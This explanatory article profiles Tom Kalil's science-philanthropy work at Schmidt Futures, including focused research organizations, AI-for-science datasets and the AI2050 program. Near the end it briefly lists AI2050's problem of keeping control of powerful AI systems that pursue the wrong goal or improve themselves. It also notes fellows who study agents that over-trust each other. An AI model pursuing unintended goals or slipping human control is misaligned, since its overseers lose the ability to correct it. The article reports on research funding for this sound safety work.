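# Tom Kalil at Schmidt Futures: science philanthropy, AI and new research institutions

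## Who is Tom Kalil, and what was his job at Schmidt Futures?

Tom Kalil is an American science and technology policy adviser who spent 16 years on the White House staffs of Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. In 2017 he became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative founded that year by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. His job was to find people and ideas in science that neither government nor investors were funding, and to interest the Schmidts in them. He left in May 2024 to start Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises other donors.

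### Sixteen years in the White House

Kalil came to science policy through election campaigns. He studied political science and international economics. In the summer of 1987 he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign, whose staff wanted him because he knew something about trade, as he told Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*. Before 1993 he represented the semiconductor industry as a trade specialist in Washington, according to the Foresight Institute's *Thomas Kalil*. In 1992 old campaign colleagues brought him to Little Rock to write position papers for Bill Clinton. Robert Rubin, the banker Clinton had picked to run the new National Economic Council, then hired Kalil, who was 29, to handle technology.

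Kalil worked for Clinton until 2001 and for Obama from 2009 to 2017, the second time as a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In the late 1990s he persuaded Clinton to launch the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a program across several agencies for research on matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. On a podcast episode, Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur* (2023), he said it had since put $38 billion into the field. Under Obama, a group of neuroscientists told him they wanted to do for their subject what the Human Genome Project had done for genetics, and he won over the heads of the three research agencies whose support the plan needed. Speechwriters shortened the pitch to "mapping the human brain", and Obama announced it in his 2013 State of the Union address. Congress normally funds research a year at a time, but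 it gave the National Institutes of Health ten years of money for its share of this BRAIN Initiative, according to HKS Student Review's *From Moonshots to Stagnation*. Kalil also helped DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, get the power to offer prize money, which it used for its self-driving car contests. He later worked with the Senate on a law that lets every federal agency offer prizes of up to $50 million. Most of this history comes from Kalil's own interviews, and many people contribute to programs of this size, so it is probably safest to credit him with "a key role" in the nanotechnology and brain programs, as Eric Schmidt did in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024).

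### The question about the president's telephone

Kalil calls this work policy entrepreneurship. Much as a business founder sees what customers lack and builds a product to supply it, a policy entrepreneur sees something that government should start or stop doing and works to make that happen. Making it happen is the hard part, because so many people share power in Washington. Kalil counted five tools that a White House staffer can use: a new law, the president's budget, an order that agencies can carry out under existing law, the president's ability to call outsiders together, and hiring. He told Clearer Thinking that someone outside government can do the job too, but only with a partner on the inside.

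Most of the people who came to see Kalil had not worked out a specific request. They told him that their subject was very important. He would agree and ask what they wanted him to do, and they would answer that he should make it a priority. When he asked what that would look like, many had no answer. So he asked them to imagine a meeting in the Oval Office where the president offers to call anyone on the planet for them, or several people at once. The president can give orders to the people who work for him, such as the head of a science agency, and can challenge everyone else. He only needs to know "who should I call and what should I ask them to do?"

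To answer the question, a visitor has to name an office, a person and an action instead of talking about "the government". Once Kalil had those, he could ask why the people on the call would see the request as in their own interest, who should make it, and what he could draft or arrange to make it easy to say yes.

Kalil used this method during the Ebola outbreak. Dan Wattendorf, a program manager at DARPA, had told him about a project to cut the time needed to develop a treatment for a new disease from years to months. When Obama prepared to ask Congress for emergency money, Kalil called Wattendorf and asked whether he could use some of it. On a Friday afternoon, the White House budget office told Kalil that every agency it had consulted opposed the idea, but that it would include the money in the request if they all agreed by Monday. The two men called the agencies, and the money was included.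 In Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation*, another podcast interview, Kalil said that they persuaded the objectors, but HKS Student Review reported that the funding went through over the active opposition of the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. Wattendorf's program also funded Moderna's early work on infectious disease, years before the company's COVID-19 vaccine.

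Kalil preferred to try this in fields where nobody had yet taken a position against him. Hardly anyone in Washington outside the science agencies had heard of nanotechnology in 1999, so no one fought it. The 1996 telecommunications bill, by contrast, set parts of one industry against each other and left little room for new ideas. Kalil has also acknowledged a weakness in his approach. He wrote in August 2022 that a person who has often seen a memo turn into a national program may push a solution without decent evidence that it will work, or miss its harmful side effects (Kalil, in *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*).

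Kalil wrote that essay at Schmidt Futures, after leaving the White House, and its main version of the question no longer involves the president. Instead, the reader imagines owning a laptop that makes any press release come true, as long as each organisation in it could plausibly be willing and able to do its part. The possible actors include philanthropists, companies and universities as well as federal agencies.

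### What Schmidt Futures was, and what Kalil did there

The Schmidts introduced Schmidt Futures as a "philanthropic initiative and venture facility for public benefit", according to the Schmidt Ocean Institute press release *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment*. It could make gifts, grants and investments, and it could back commercial projects that had a public purpose.

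Schmidt Futures was legally a limited liability company (LLC), the form that many private American businesses take. As of May 2024, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, the LLC was running the initiative "charitably" as a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation with charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. According to the same page, earlier activities drew on a mixture of charitable and non-charitable money.

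Schmidt Futures took proposals by invitation only, so much of Kalil's job was finding them. According to his official biography, he led initiatives to apply technology to social problems, improve science policy and pursue "21st century moonshots". He described himself more modestly to Clearer Thinking, as an adviser to philanthropists. He did not run the organisation; Eric Braverman was chief executive for most of Kalil's time there. The Schmidts made the final decisions on large sums, including whether to fund a new kind of research institution when Kalil brought them a proposal for one. He said that things happened faster than in his old job, but that he could hardly imagine launching something as big as the nanotechnology program from any other post.

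Kalil's 2017 journal article, *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*, lists him as senior advisor to the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Group and entrepreneur-in-residence at the University of California, Berkeley. He was chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures by April 2019, when Wiblin and Harris published their interview with him.

### People before projects

Schmidt Futures put much of its effort into choosing people first and then asking them which problem they wanted to solve. It also did some of what a typical foundation does, which is to pick a problem, a region and a theory of how change happens, and then look for applicants who fit. AVPN's *Schmidt Futures*, a profile by a network of social investors in Asia, describes the people-first approach as "risk transfer", in which private money makes the first bet on a person and government or business can follow if the bet succeeds.

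Schmidt Futures had programs for people at different stages of their careers. Through Rise, which the Schmidts called their flagship, it looked for people aged 15 to 17 anywhere in the world. It ran Rise with the Rhodes Trust, which runs the Rhodes scholarships at Oxford, and planned an annual competition from 2020 with at least 100 winners. Support could include scholarships, career services and funding, and the Schmidts meant the program to continue for decades.

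The Schmidt Science Fellows program, also with the Rhodes Trust, dates from 2017. It pays for people who have just finished a doctorate in the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics or computing to do a year of postdoctoral research in a different discipline. Fellows can go to a leading laboratory anywhere in the world, and they get mentors and a series of joint meetings, according to the Rhodes Trust's *About Schmidt Science Fellows*. The third program, the Innovation Fellows, was for mid-career people with an idea they wanted to pursue. One was Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who was ready to leave the AI company DeepMind for his idea.

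In 2019 the Schmidts committed $1 billion to finding and supporting talent across their philanthropic organisations, with Schmidt Futures and Rise as one part. People sometimes attribute the full amount to Rise alone. The couple's announcement gives no separate budget for any of the three programs.

Kalil favors working this way because most funders want proof that an idea will work before they fund it, and people have little proof when they are just starting. He told Clearer Thinking that the National Institutes of Health can fund only 10 to 20 percent of the proposals it receives, so one reviewer who finds the preliminary data thin can sink an application. Researchers joke that they must do the experiment before they can apply for the grant. Kalil also cited a survey of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a quick-turnaround fund from the start of the pandemic to which Eric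 Schmidt contributed. As he remembered it, 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked.

That number is good evidence that able scientists feel constrained, but much weaker evidence that the work they would rather do is better. It also comes from researchers a funder had already selected, many of them at top universities. The argument fits some of the three programs better than others. Kalil had in mind people like a teenager with a project and no connections, or a mid-career scientist with a plan that no agency has a budget line for. But a new PhD bound for a world-class laboratory has usually passed several selections already, and the Science Fellows program mainly offers such a person the freedom to change fields.

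It is hard to say how much of this was Kalil's doing. He spoke for all three programs in public and personally used the Innovation Fellows program to support Marblestone. But Schmidt Futures had a separate executive for its talent work, Elizabeth Young McNally, so Rise and the Science Fellows are best seen as the organisation's programs rather than his.

### The moonshot test

Choosing goals was closer to Kalil's own job. At the White House he used to ask people what the twenty-first century's equivalent of Kennedy's moon landing should be, and he brought the question to Schmidt Futures. In *Q&A*, a September 2019 interview with the global development news site Devex, he explained what he would count as an answer. A moonshot has to help solve an important economic, social or scientific problem. It needs a clear finish line, so that everyone can tell when the job is done. It also helps a great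 deal to have a convincing answer to "why now?", meaning some recent change that has made a previously impossible goal achievable, such as a scientific insight, a cheaper technology, a new business model or a shift in policy.

Teleportation was his example of a failure. It is very ambitious, but nobody knows how to do it. A vaccine that works against most strains of flu did better, as did a plan to breed iron, zinc and vitamin A into every staple crop in the regions where poor diets stunt children's growth. Kalil later gave HKS Student Review a fuller example of "why now?". Illegal deforestation used to be very hard to police. Then small, cheap satellites began to photograph the planet every day, software became able to detect the changes automatically, and Norway started paying Brazil to keep its forests standing.

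He wanted only some development money to go this way. He thought public and private donors should also keep funding measures that careful trials had already shown to work, much as a pension fund might put 5 percent of its assets into venture capital and keep much of the rest in safer investments.

The test fits a little awkwardly with the policy of backing people first, because it starts from the goal. Kalil did not apply it to everything. In the same interview he praised a grant to Manu Prakash, a Stanford researcher who had built a $3 microscope. Schmidt Futures and the Moore Foundation were supporting cheap scientific tools of this kind so that people in poor countries could work on local problems that outsiders "may not even be aware of". Such a project can't have a set endpoint, because nobody knows beforehand what its users will look at.

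### How it ended

Schmidt Futures split into smaller parts shortly before Kalil left. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that Braverman resigned in August 2023 to start his own charity with seed money from the Schmidts, and that McNally and the chief scientist, Stuart Feldman, took over as joint chief executives. On 3 October the founders announced a move to "more focused teams and organizations" (Schmidt and Schmidt (2023), in *An Update From our Founders*).

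The science side became Schmidt Sciences, with Feldman as president. The Schmidts wrote in *Introducing Schmidt Sciences* that it "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* give 2024 as its founding year and describe it as another LLC under the same Schmidt foundation, with research centers for AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and science systems. The Science Fellows also moved, and MIT CBMM's notice about the 2024 awards, *Schmidt Sciences Polymath Program awards $2.5M grants to six pioneering researchers*, lists them as a Schmidt Sciences program. Schmidt Futures still existed in May 2024, with a narrower description of its work as projects on "specific, finite problems".

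Kalil left Schmidt Futures that month. When his new organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, announced its launch on 6 May, it already called him the former chief innovation officer. The parting seems to have been friendly, because the Schmidts made the founding donation to Renaissance. He would not tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy how much they gave (*How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution*, 2024). Kalil stayed involved in work he had helped to start at Schmidt Futures, as chair of Convergent Research, the nonprofit that grew out of Marblestone's fellowship.

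## What is a focused research organization, and what did Kalil do to create the first ones?

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit with a chief executive and a full-time team that works for a fixed number of years to build one tool, dataset or technology for other people to use. Kalil chairs Convergent Research, which starts FROs. Its founders, Marblestone and Gamick, write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that when it launched its first FROs, it looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years.

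Two researchers proposed the FRO. Kalil encouraged them, got one of them a fellowship, spent a year with him looking for projects, and took the results to the Schmidts, who paid for the first two FROs.

### Why nobody was paying for this work

Biotech companies use microbes to make dairy proteins or break down waste, but they rely on a handful of species that laboratories have used for decades. Other species, such as those that thrive in extreme heat, might do some jobs better. To find out, someone first has to learn how to grow them and edit their genes. Adam Marblestone explained to Peters, in *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, why this rarely happens. A company that needs a product within a few years will pick an organism it already understands. A university scientist needs an interesting paper to win the next grant, and can't write one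 about a microbe that nobody can work with yet.

Investors have a more general reason to stay away. If a project's whole purpose is to produce a huge dataset and give it away, the result is a public good that everyone can use whether or not they paid, so there is no income to repay investors. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that a venture capitalist would quickly end a meeting about such a project by asking how they would get their money back.

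He thought the problem at universities was subtler. Graduate students and postdocs advance by showing what they personally contributed, usually as the first or only author of a paper. If a project needs 20 people to build one machine, most of them will have little individual work to point to.

The center grant is governments' standard way to pay for mid-sized projects. Kalil told Hear This Idea that such a grant often involves three universities and 20 lead researchers, each of whom "feels morally entitled to 5% of the budget". On a $50 million grant, that comes to $2.5 million each, or $500,000 a year for five years. Suppose the goal is an open dataset that requires a $15 million automated laboratory. Six of the researchers would have to give up their entire shares to pay for the laboratory, while the other 14 kept theirs. Because the laboratory would do little for the six researchers' own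 careers, the grant would probably produce 20 separate sets of papers instead of the dataset.

With the same $50 million, or $10 million a year, a single team under a chief executive can order the laboratory at the start and hire engineers whose only job is to run it. If the method fails, the chief executive can move people and money to another, which is very hard to do among 20 colleagues of equal standing.

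Kalil offered no data for the 5 percent, and it is probably an exaggeration. Big collaborations can produce shared data, as the Human Genome Project did over 13 years. But governments set up such projects one at a time, and Marblestone and Gamick call them "rare one-offs". FROs are proposed for projects perhaps a hundredth of that size, which are too big for one laboratory but too small for their own act of Congress.

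### How the first two came about

The idea began in Ed Boyden's neuroscience laboratory at MIT, according to a history published by MIT (2025). Marblestone joined the laboratory in 2014, and Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne were doctoral students there. They had all tried to start large brain-mapping projects and found little support for a mid-sized, nonprofit engineering team that wanted to build scientific tools. Rodriques argued for a new kind of organization in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. The group had met Kalil while he was still at the White House, and he encouraged them to write up the idea.

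Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) made their proposal to the US government in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, published on 24 September 2020 through the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. They urged the next administration to create 16 FROs in four years for about $1 billion. Each would get $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. They also distinguished FROs, which would employ their own staff, from DARPA, whose program managers pay outside laboratories and companies to do the work.

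Marblestone persuaded Kalil that he was serious by offering to leave DeepMind and spend the next ten years on the idea. Kalil got him support through Schmidt Futures' Innovation Fellows program. MIT's history mentions a 2020 fellowship at FAS instead, and Marblestone seems to have held both.

The two men then spent a year interviewing more than 100 scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. They asked each whether this kind of funding, if it existed, could remove a bottleneck in their field. Kalil's version, which resembles his question about the president's telephone, was to ask what they would do as chief executive of a $50 million research nonprofit. He thought researchers had never asked themselves this because nobody was offering them such a job. Marblestone and Gamick later found, similarly, that it often makes no sense for scientists to sketch a plan on this scale unless someone is credibly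 offering to fund it. So it mattered that the question came from Schmidt Futures, which had the money.

Once they had enough good ideas, they took them to Eric and Wendy Schmidt, who decided to support two FROs. On 12 October 2021 Schmidt Futures (2021) announced Convergent Research together with E11 Bio, which develops tools for mapping the brain's wiring, and Cultivarium, which works on the neglected microbes. Schmidt Futures wanted Convergent to find other donors too. In March 2023 Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, joined Schmidt Futures in a $50 million commitment that launched two more FROs, Parallel Squared Technology Institute and EvE Bio. By then Convergent had received more than 300 proposals, according to Schmidt Futures (2023).

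Accounts differ slightly on whether Kalil is a founder of Convergent. MIT says that he, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick used the first donations to launch it, but Marblestone and Gamick describe only themselves as its founders. All three, with Rodriques and two others, made the case for FROs in *Nature* in 2022 (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*). The MIT group seems to deserve credit for the concept, and Kalil for much of the work of turning it into something a donor could fund.

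### What the FROs have produced

Schmidt Futures supported E11 Bio and Cultivarium from the start. E11 Bio wants to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper, but has not yet done so. When it started, scientists could map around 100,000 neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain. In 2024 it previewed a method called PRISM, which it had used to map part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Cultivarium has released software that predicts from a microbe's genome what conditions it needs to grow.

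Parallel Squared, which Schmidt Futures and Griffin funded, has a more measurable result. It works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, and its goal at launch was to measure them in single cells at a hundredth of the usual cost. In a December 2025 interview, published by FAS as *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone said FROs had already improved the cost-performance of proteomics 27-fold. If that figure is comparable to the original goal, Parallel Squared still needs almost a fourfold improvement to reach it. EvE Bio, which had the same two funders, set out to publish the largest open dataset of which drugs act on which human proteins, and Marblestone said the largest such map was now out.

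The best-known case is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean FRO (2023) announced its creation on 25 July 2023, with money from Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. Schmidt Futures was not among those donors, but it had provided the core funding for Convergent, which incubated the project, according to the Sloan Foundation's description of its grant.

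Google DeepMind used Lean in 2024 when its AI first reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the Lean FRO's own history.

The FRO deserves only part of the credit for this. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, ten years before the FRO existed, and volunteers have written much of the mathematics that people now build on. The FRO's job was to make Lean faster, easier to use and better at filling in steps automatically. This unglamorous engineering earns academics few papers, so Lean is still a good example of the gap that Kalil and Marblestone described.

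Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) gives a small example of the same point. Volunteers working a few hours at weekends had been making slow progress on a large project to put proofs into Lean. Then a workshop brought people together to work on the remaining pieces for eight hours a day, and they finished in five days. The difference in pace is large, though the workshop's leader, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, isn't neutral, since he is on the Lean FRO's advisory board.

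### Britain and the National Science Foundation

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors and launched almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. That is around $35 million per FRO, ignoring Convergent's own costs. The Schmidts are still among the funders, along with Wellcome, the OpenAI Foundation, the US weather and oceans agency NOAA and many others.

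The model spread to Britain partly through Schmidt Futures. In March 2023 the British government promised up to £50 million for new kinds of research institution, including FROs, and Schmidt Futures was to help find more money. Bind Research, a British FRO that works on proteins with no fixed shape, later won government support without going through Convergent.

In April 2026 Convergent launched its first two FROs outside the United States, with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope system that can follow the connections between neurons in living animals over time. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure ecosystems and forecast how they will change, according to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026). Both are initial awards, and Echo Labs' is well below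 the $20 million that Convergent used to treat as the minimum.

The American government acted later but with more money. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a plan to spend up to $1 billion on independent research organizations. Rodriques and Marblestone had asked for the same sum five years earlier. In May 2026 NSF renamed the program X-Labs and raised the figure to $1.5 billion over ten years.

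R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes the three phases of X-Labs. Selected teams first get up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. Teams that pass a review can then receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and those that pass a second review can get the same again. A team that completed all three phases would cost between $40 million and $300 million, so the $1.5 billion budget would pay for between five and 37 teams.

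The planning phase was due to start in December 2026. Early that month, NSF's program page listed no winning teams, but it did list a January 2027 webinar for prospective applicants under the program's newest topic. R&D World reported that NSF had not yet written the criteria for advancing teams from planning to the first large awards.

X-Labs may not fund many FROs in the original sense. NSF wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment", but FROs were supposed to make things that investors would never pay for. Rodriques seems to have anticipated the problem. On the day NSF announced the plan, he told FAS that the government already had many programs promoting commercialization, and that this one should allow work that is open source or far from any market.

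### What happens when the money runs out

Rodriques and Marblestone wanted each FRO to run for a fixed term, renewed only in exceptional cases, so that it would not drift from its purpose or continue out of habit. Before closing, it would license or release what it had made and help its staff find their next jobs.

A public good is as hard to sell in year six as it was in year one. A finished dataset can sit on a server at little cost, but software breaks when nobody updates it, and a specialized microscope needs people who know how to run it. Convergent therefore makes every FRO plan from the beginning for how its work will continue. An FRO can become a lasting nonprofit, hand its work to a government body, or turn into a company. Each one also recruits a committee of experts to help find users and a permanent home. Maintaining something usually costs much less than building it, so a foundation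 that would never have paid for the first version might pay for its upkeep.

There are few cases to judge by so far. Marblestone said in December 2025 that a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits and that he expected the first major commercial spinouts soon. The Lean FRO gave itself five years, until July 2028, to make Lean self-sustaining, and the Sloan Foundation described a plan to create a separate Lean Foundation. For now, Lean depends on donors. Alex Gerko, who founded a trading firm, gave $10 million to the Lean FRO and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*. Kalil's new organization is hosting the Mathlib part.

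### Who picks the projects, and do they work?

The original proposal suggested that one program manager should choose projects, because committees tend to reject ideas on which experts disagree. Convergent has had outside scientists review all of its FROs, but it treats their comments as advice. The first choices also depended a good deal on personal networks. Andrew Payne, who leads E11 Bio, helped develop the FRO concept in Boyden's laboratory. He was an obvious candidate because he had worked on the problem for years, but an open competition might have found others. The British round was closer to an open competition. Nearly 100 teams applied, five spent six months developing their plans, and two of the resulting organizations launched.

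Marblestone and Gamick acknowledge that copying DARPA's habit of fixing numerical milestones years ahead did not work, because research did not keep to the schedule. Teams now have a stable long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. Some founders struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing staff, so Convergent recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Good scientists were mostly willing to take jobs without tenure or shares, despite earlier worries that they would refuse. The two founders name no FRO that failed outright, which is a little surprising for a portfolio of high-risk projects. The selection may have been very good, it may be too early to tell, or some projects may have failed in less obvious ways.

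These results come mainly from Convergent's leaders, its donors and MIT, not from an independent evaluation. Marblestone told MIT that "no other entity could have released these tools", and that claim most needs testing. Convergent had received 300 proposals by 2023 and funded only a few, so someone could check how many of the others a university or company went on to build. If hardly any were built, the gap is real. If many were, FROs may mostly be speeding up work that would have happened without them. That could still be worth $35 million in some fields, but it is a weaker argument for FROs.

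Rodriques said in December 2025 that the model was "still an experiment". Marblestone thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years, both by their tools and by the companies, partnerships and larger programs that grow out of them. For E11 Bio and Cultivarium, that would mean waiting until 2031.

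## What did Kalil want AI to do for science, and what did Schmidt Futures fund?

Kalil wanted science funders to work out why AI had succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins, then create the same conditions in other fields. That mostly meant paying for large public datasets and agreeing on how to score the models that learn from them. He argued this in the Federation of American Scientists' August 2022 interview *AI for science*, speaking for himself and not for Schmidt Futures. The best-known AI program at Schmidt Futures, AI2050, had a broader purpose, and Eric Schmidt, not Kalil, led it.

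### Why AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system built by DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. By the summer of 2022 researchers had used it on more than 200 million proteins from about a million species, almost every protein known to science. Kalil expected some of the predictions to be wrong but still thought AlphaFold was a huge advance.

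He told Clearer Thinking that DeepMind needed three things before it could do this: a well-defined problem, public data and an agreed way to compare algorithms. The problem was to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Laboratories had spent decades adding the structures they worked out to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. To compare algorithms, the organizers of a contest called CASP ask teams every two years to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. DeepMind then put 18 people and a great deal of computing power on the problem.

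Kalil cited an estimate by unnamed experts that recreating the Protein Data Bank would cost $15 billion, which is what 150,000 structures would cost at $100,000 each. The archive grew because thousands of biologists worked out structures for their own research and journals came to require them to deposit the results, not because anyone decided to spend $15 billion on training data for AI. It is therefore excellent evidence that such a dataset can be valuable, but much weaker evidence that a funder could order one.

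### The common task method

Kalil borrowed a name for this way of organizing research, the common task method, from the linguist Mark Liberman. Teams compete to train the best model for the same problem. The method has four elements:

- a task with a precise mathematical definition
- a high-quality public dataset in a standard format
- one or more numerical scores
- a leaderboard that ranks the best methods and changes as new results come in

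Kalil approvingly quoted the statistician David Donoho, who has argued that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that used this method systematically, such as translation and speech recognition. But Donoho was looking back at successes, and a funder would also want to know how many fields set up a dataset and a leaderboard and made no progress.

Erika DeBenedictis, a computational physicist and synthetic biologist, proposed a fifth element, the ability to generate new data on demand. If the data never change, teams can overfit their models, tuning them to do well on one test without getting better at the underlying problem. Fresh data expose this. New data also allow active learning, in which the model helps choose each experiment so that the results improve it more. Teams can also start with a small dataset and add to it.

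Chemistry is a good example of what all this would take, because companies own many of its key datasets. Suppose chemists want a model that predicts a reaction's yield, the amount of desired product it makes, from the starting chemicals and conditions. Published papers are poor training data because chemists mostly publish the reactions that worked, and laboratories don't all measure in the same way. For a common task, an automated laboratory might run 100,000 reactions by one procedure and record the failures too. The organizers could publish 90,000 of the results, hold back 10,000 that involve unfamiliar chemicals, and rank teams by how accurately they predict the withheld yields.

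If each reaction cost $50, the dataset would cost $5 million, and a researcher with a $500,000 grant could run only a tenth of it. Even the full 100,000 reactions would cover only 1 percent of the 10 million combinations possible when 1,000 chemicals are paired with 1,000 others under ten sets of conditions. With DeBenedictis's addition, the laboratory could follow the first round with the reactions on which the leading models disagree most, instead of another random sample. It could also change what it measures. Michael Frumkin of Google Accelerated Science told Kalil that researchers may not identify the right thing to predict at the start. Chemists might find, for example, that a high yield is little use if they can't purify the product.

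### Why these datasets are scarce

Shared datasets have the same funding problem as other public goods, and journals may not consider them novel enough to publish. Grant agencies ask for data-sharing plans, but Kalil says the agencies do not enforce them. A single researcher also cannot decide which score a whole field should use.

Kalil believed that, as with FROs, researchers rarely think of such datasets because nobody is offering to pay for them. Instead, they ask what data they can already get or could collect with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million.

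Kalil acknowledged that the main American science agencies had begun to invest in AI for science, but he wanted them to make data cheaper as well as buy more of it. His model was the National Institutes of Health program that aimed to cut the cost of sequencing a human genome to $1,000. In the chemistry example, cutting the price of a reaction from $50 to $5 would yield as much data as raising the budget tenfold.

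Kalil's most unusual suggestion was to have one person propose a dataset and a different team build it. Most grant programs are designed for people who carry out their own ideas. A chemist may know which dataset the field needs but be unable to get companies to release their data, persuade rivals to accept a common score and raise several million dollars. Kalil suggested that agencies hold competitions for short written proposals, with cash prizes for the best. If researchers published their proposals, a better-placed team could take them up. Entrants would also say whether industry might share the cost or provide existing data, including the results of failed experiments.

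This would be cheap and seems worth trying, but it deals with the easier half of the problem. A $50,000 prize might identify the right chemistry dataset, but somebody would still have to find the $5 million. Having someone else build the dataset also has a drawback, because the person who thought of it often knows best which shortcuts would ruin it.

### Chasing the top score

Kalil also reported that some researchers object to the common task method because of "SOTA-chasing" (SOTA stands for "state of the art"). They complain that when a field cares too much about beating the current record, people stop treating other kinds of research as legitimate, compete where they should cooperate, and exaggerate their results with talk of "super-human" performance. Someone who improves the dataset may also get less credit than whoever tops the leaderboard.

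He had little to offer against this beyond mentioning that some fields dominated by small improvements in a score had added a separate conference track for "Wild and Crazy Ideas". That gives speculative work an audience, but it doesn't fund the work or help its author get a job. Kalil knew the general problem well, and told Clearer Thinking that when schools judge teachers by test results, some concentrate on the students just below the pass mark and neglect everyone else.

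Fresh data make a test harder to game, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Frumkin's point is probably the better answer, since a laboratory that can produce new kinds of data lets researchers change what they measure. But scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, which makes the leaderboard less useful.

### What Schmidt Futures paid for

The Schmidt Futures program closest to Kalil's argument was the 2022 BioAutomation Challenge, a competition that DeBenedictis ran with the organization's support. Kalil publicly cited her work as an example. There is no clear record of whether he designed the competition or chose to fund it.

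The Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowships were much bigger. Schmidt Futures announced the $148 million program in October 2022 to help people with new doctorates in science and engineering use AI in their own fields. The program is still running, and the University of Toronto's *Meet U of T’s newest cohort* (2026) introduces 11 new fellows, whose subjects include the history of the Milky Way, climate adaptation and water management. The fellowships fit Kalil's view that the natural sciences had been slow to adopt ideas already standard in machine learning, but he has no documented role in them.

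AI2050 also began in 2022, when the Schmidts committed $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt conceived it and chairs it with James Manyika, a technology researcher who had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. Schmidt Futures did not mention Kalil in its announcement. The program asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out very well for society, and to say which problems people must have solved. The first fellows included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was working on making AI easier to interpret and provably safe, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

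Fellows have to work on at least one of ten "hard problems", set out by Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*. Three of them, in the June 2023 version, deal directly with safety and misuse:

- Problem 2 covers the faults of AI systems in use, such as bias, false statements, privacy failures and poor security.
- Problem 3 is about keeping control of increasingly powerful AI. It includes systems that pursue the wrong goal or improve themselves, and catastrophic risks.
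- Problem 8 covers misuse and rivalry between countries and companies, including autonomous weapons and races in which developers neglect safety.

Problem 1, however, is to overcome the technical limits of current AI and make it more powerful, up to and including artificial general intelligence. AI2050 can therefore fund fellows working on either making AI more capable or keeping it under control. Kalil's interest in scientific discovery falls mostly under problem 4, using AI to address humanity's greatest challenges.

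AI2050 moved to Schmidt Sciences after Schmidt Futures split up. The 2025 group of 28 fellows was to receive $18 million over three years and brought the total to 99 fellows at 42 institutions, according to the University of Cambridge. The 2026 group, also 28 fellows, will share up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). That is an average of up to about $570,000 each, or $190,000 a year. A grant that size can make a real difference to a young professor, but it is also about the size that Kalil said keeps researchers from thinking about transformative datasets. Schmidt Sciences chooses the fellows from closed nominations, so the program also doesn't produce the public stock of ideas that Kalil wanted from open competitions.

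Several of the 2026 fellows work on safety. Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon is developing ways to get general-purpose robots to predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Francis Bach at the French research institute Inria plans an external check on AI systems that use tools and make recommendations. The check would assess whether the evidence supports an action or the system should defer. Sahar Abdelnabi in Tübingen studies what happens when AI agents trust each other too much.

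### Schmidt Sciences' safety grants

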